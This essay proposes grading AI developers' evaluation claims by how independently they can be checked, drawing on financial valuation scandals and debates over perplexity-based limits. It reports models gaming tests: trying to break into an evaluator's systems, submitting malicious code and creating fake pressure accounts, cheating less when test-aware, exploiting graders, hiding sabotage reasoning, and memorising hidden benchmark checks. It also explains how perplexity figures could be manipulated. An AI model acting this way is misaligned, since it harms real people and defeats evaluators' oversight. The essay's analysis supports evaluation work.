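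A broken test can also make a model look incapable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation so that no model could solve it. AISI reports that the model under test tried to cheat instead, running code on an outside server in an attempt to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A reader who saw only the failed score would have learned nothing about the model's ability and missed the attempted break-in, which was the most worrying part of the result.

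When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to catch such problems by having an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and by giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. The checklist seems worthwhile, but relying on it means that even a Grade B result can depend partly on the developer's word.

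### A tested version that differs from the product

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) also investigated, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

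This Grade B evidence is alarming, but the runs took place without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to cybersecurity requests in Fable 5, the version for general release. So a company that uses Fable 5 can't conclude that one run in five would have this result.

It is easier to make the opposite mistake and treat a Grade A result for Fable 5 as good evidence about Mythos 5. The result might show only that the safeguards work, and the company's own staff or vetted customers may use Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions.

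### Models that recognise tests

Before the release of Mythos 5.2, AISI tested whether the model suspected it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

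A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model counts only transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice, and the figures for its three predecessors were between 32% and 36%. But as cheema complains, Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

An outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

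| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 exploited a weak grader on a separate, ordinary programming task. If the pattern holds, anyone who reruns an obvious honesty benchmark will find a low rate of cheating, partly because the benchmark is obvious.

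OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

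The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, but they come from different models and tasks. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its models behave better in real use than in tests, and only OpenAI has the production data.

Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the July exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. But it also attacked frequently in setups where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, because in July the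 model was wrong about the people it targeted.

Other developers' models also recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

Graders can allow for this by stating claims narrowly. "Fable 5.2 cheats in 7% of runs of this benchmark" could earn an A. "Fable 5.2 rarely cheats" also depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test. If only the developer has examined that assumption, the broader claim gets a D at best, no matter how many people rerun the benchmark.

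### Predictions from finance

Nobody uses the five grades yet, so there are no cases of gaming to examine. But each method from finance suggests something developers might do, and current reporting offers some evidence about it.

| What companies did in finance | Prediction for AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled their own estimates as Level 2 | Developers present results as easier to check than they are | Examples that could mislead readers, but no sign of intent |
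| Switched to pricing firms that gave higher values | Developers choose lenient evaluators or publish the best of many tests | Documented for one public leaderboard, not for safety tests |
| Bought bonds that few others could value | Developers move their claims to private tests | Some movement, with good innocent explanations |
| Corrupted an outside pricing service | Developers or their models influence an outside test | Strong evidence of leaked tests, little about how they leaked |

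### Claiming a better grade than the evidence deserves

A public benchmark makes a result look like a Grade A claim even when outsiders can't use the model. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* points out that only about fifty vetted partners could use the model. Those scores would get a D without an outside check.

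A borrowed name can also mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Anthropic built its own version. According to an online reference page called *Epoch AI*, most of the models in Anthropic's version come from Epoch's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal, and the scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones. A reader who knows the public index could easily trust Anthropic's version as much.

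Neither case is misreporting like that found among insurers. An insurer that labels its own estimate Level 2 misstates its evidence, whereas Anthropic openly restricted access to Mythos Preview. The reader makes the mistake here, so a grader should check who can use the model before giving any public benchmark score an A.

### Shopping for evaluators

The best-known example of this is from outside AI safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

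Testing many variants of a model and publishing the best score inflates that score even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance shifts each one's measured score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 27 will then score about 10 points too high on average. A developer could do the same with a safety test by publishing only the result for the variant with the lowest measured rate of misbehaviour. A public log of every attempt, including those on unreleased variants, would guard against this too.

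There is no well-documented case of a developer dropping a safety evaluator because its findings were harsh, but this is weak reassurance. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually give outsiders access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so readers can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Opinion shopping among insurers came to light because insurers had to disclose who priced each bond, whereas AI developers have no comparable duty.

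Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. They also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body would need to publish more of its findings than the PCAOB can.

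AI developers can also fund the creation of tests used to evaluate their models. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it broke the promise. But a FrontierMath score measured by Epoch would get the same B as a score from a body that took no money and shared no answers. A reader would see the difference only in the independence note beside the grade.

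### Moving claims to tests that nobody else can run

Sen and Sharma argued that insurers moved into bonds that regulators couldn't compare. Developers could similarly replace public benchmarks with internal ones, and some public benchmarks have disappeared from their reports.

On the general-knowledge test MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because the test no longer distinguished their models.

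That explanation is convincing, and the risk of leaks gives developers another good reason to prefer private questions. Honest and dishonest developers would both drop public tests, so the disappearance of those tests is poor evidence of gaming. Their choice of replacement would be better evidence. A developer that only wants fresh questions could let an outside body write and keep them, and its claims could still earn a B. If most developers chose internal tests even where a good outside one existed, the suspicion of gaming would be harder to dismiss. Anyone could check for this by counting how many of each developer's claims get each grade and comparing the counts across system cards.

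### Influencing the outside measure

Infinity Q's founder altered the service that valued his funds. The closest parallel in AI is a model that has learned the contents of an outside test, and there is strong evidence that this happens.

Terminal-Bench gives AI agents practical tasks and grades them with hidden checks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, without giving vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions for the task, it gave all four of the ranges that the hidden checks use. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes this and reports how often the model produced such rules:

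| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| While solving tasks normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| When asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

An AI judge counted the cases and could have misjudged some of them, but the difference between the two models is large. The paper also describes an earlier audit in which K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it.

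The paper also compared 89 familiar programming tasks with slightly modified versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the modified tasks may be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

None of this shows that any developer deliberately trained on the tests. Test material spreads across the internet, and developers gather enormous quantities of training data, so a test could end up in that data by accident. The only evidence of a leak may be the model's suspicious knowledge of the test, whereas Velissaris left altered code and forged documents.

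Unlike a bond, an AI model can interfere with its own evaluation, as AISI discovered when a model tried to get into its systems. A model can also mislead the people who read its work. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued sabotage that it had already reasoned about, its private reasoning conflicted with what it told users, according to AISI. The figure was 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. A Grade C reviewer who receives transcripts without the reasoning could miss most of these conflicts.

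### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

A proposal from November 2026 would give a number that developers calculate for themselves a much larger role. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The usual form is its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

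N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a log-perplexity of 1.39, and one that gave 50% would have 0.69. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This approach is attractive because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability to test for.

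OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. From these, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on text from its private codebase, so METR could analyse the trend but could not check any of the figures. The figures get a D on the five-grade scale.

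That is good enough for a research finding but not for a binding limit, because the developer would be calculating the number that determines whether it has to stop.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

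| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole from 19 public models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on the public index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says that slowdown might still be worth having.

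Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change a model's perplexity by changing how they train it or format the test. Under a limit, a developer would want its model's perplexity to look high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but might otherwise be brilliant. More subtly, a developer could make one token in a hundred a thousand times less likely than the model naturally would, which would raise log-perplexity by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. At the recent pace in OpenAI's figures, that would hide more than five months of progress.

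Even honest log-perplexity figures from two companies may not be comparable, because log-perplexity is an average per token and companies can divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.77. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

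The third objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Kaplan is probably right that perplexity alone is too narrow, and Ivanov's public data support him. But outsiders can't check the Anthropic index he uses either, because most of its benchmarks are internal. Replacing one private number with several would give companies more numbers to choose from. Outsiders would gain more if an independent body kept a secret collection of text and measured every company's model on it, perhaps inside a secure enclave. The perplexity figures could then earn a B, though they would still leave out reinforcement learning.

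### Where the comparison with finance fails

A bank that overvalues a loan may be found out when it sells the loan, but no comparable event tests most safety claims. Suppose one person thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another thinks 5%. A year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the first person is right (99% against 95%), so it shifts the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.04. It would take about 56 such years for the evidence to favour that estimate by ten to one, and nobody will be using the model by then.

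Claims about a model's everyday behaviour are easier to test against later events. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between how its models behave in evaluations and in real use, which is close to the backtesting that fund boards require. The Institute for Security and Technology wants companies to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release with live monitoring. Such monitoring works for frequent faults, such as cheating on programming tasks, because they produce enough cases to count.

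Bonds are also easier to compare because several insurers can own the same one, and closer supervision seemed to help only with bonds that several insurers owned. Repeated outside tests of one AI model are the nearest substitute, but they work less well, partly because the model keeps changing. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

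With so few attempts, two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulation that no model had completed before. A tester who compared the two versions' results without noticing that the versions differed might have accused someone of measuring badly.

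Outside testers can also miss the same problem. Agreement between them is informative when their evidence is independent, but if the model recognises both evaluations, their agreement may show only that it behaves consistently in tests. A second test therefore adds most when it works differently from the first, for example by examining the model's internal states or its conduct in real use.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. So although the two bodies agree on the measurements, they still don't know whether the newer models are safer.

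### Whether grading punishes candour

The most practical objection to the scale is that it could discourage companies from being open about their testing. A developer that runs a hundred internal tests and describes them all will get a long list of Ds, while a competitor that publishes only two public benchmark scores will get only As. Buyers who compare the lists carelessly will favor the competitor, which gives the first developer a reason to publish less.

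OpenAI's perplexity figures are a good test of this. They get a D, yet METR used them to find the sharp acceleration of 2026. Pachocki acknowledges that they also show competitors where OpenAI stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for sharing them and quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who also thanked it and said this was more than Anthropic had shared. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve less than two weeks after OpenAI's. OpenAI's candour brought praise and a competitor's data, and nobody seems to have minded that the figures were impossible to check.

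Much of the objection comes from treating the grades as a score for the company. The scale does reward disclosure, because publishing a method raises a claim from E to D and staying silent earns nothing. Anyone comparing developers should start from a fixed list of questions, such as whether the model helps with biological weapons and how often it deceives users, and leave a visible blank where a developer has made no claim. The competitor with two As would then have mostly blanks.

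A developer can also invite checks on what it discloses. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If the evaluators publish what they checked, the claims' grade could rise from D to C.

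A buyer in a hurry may simply ask for Grade A evidence, and developers would respond by running more public benchmarks, including ones that have little to do with the risk. A purchasing rule would do less damage if it required the best grade available for each risk and allowed a well-described internal test where a public one would be dangerous or useless.
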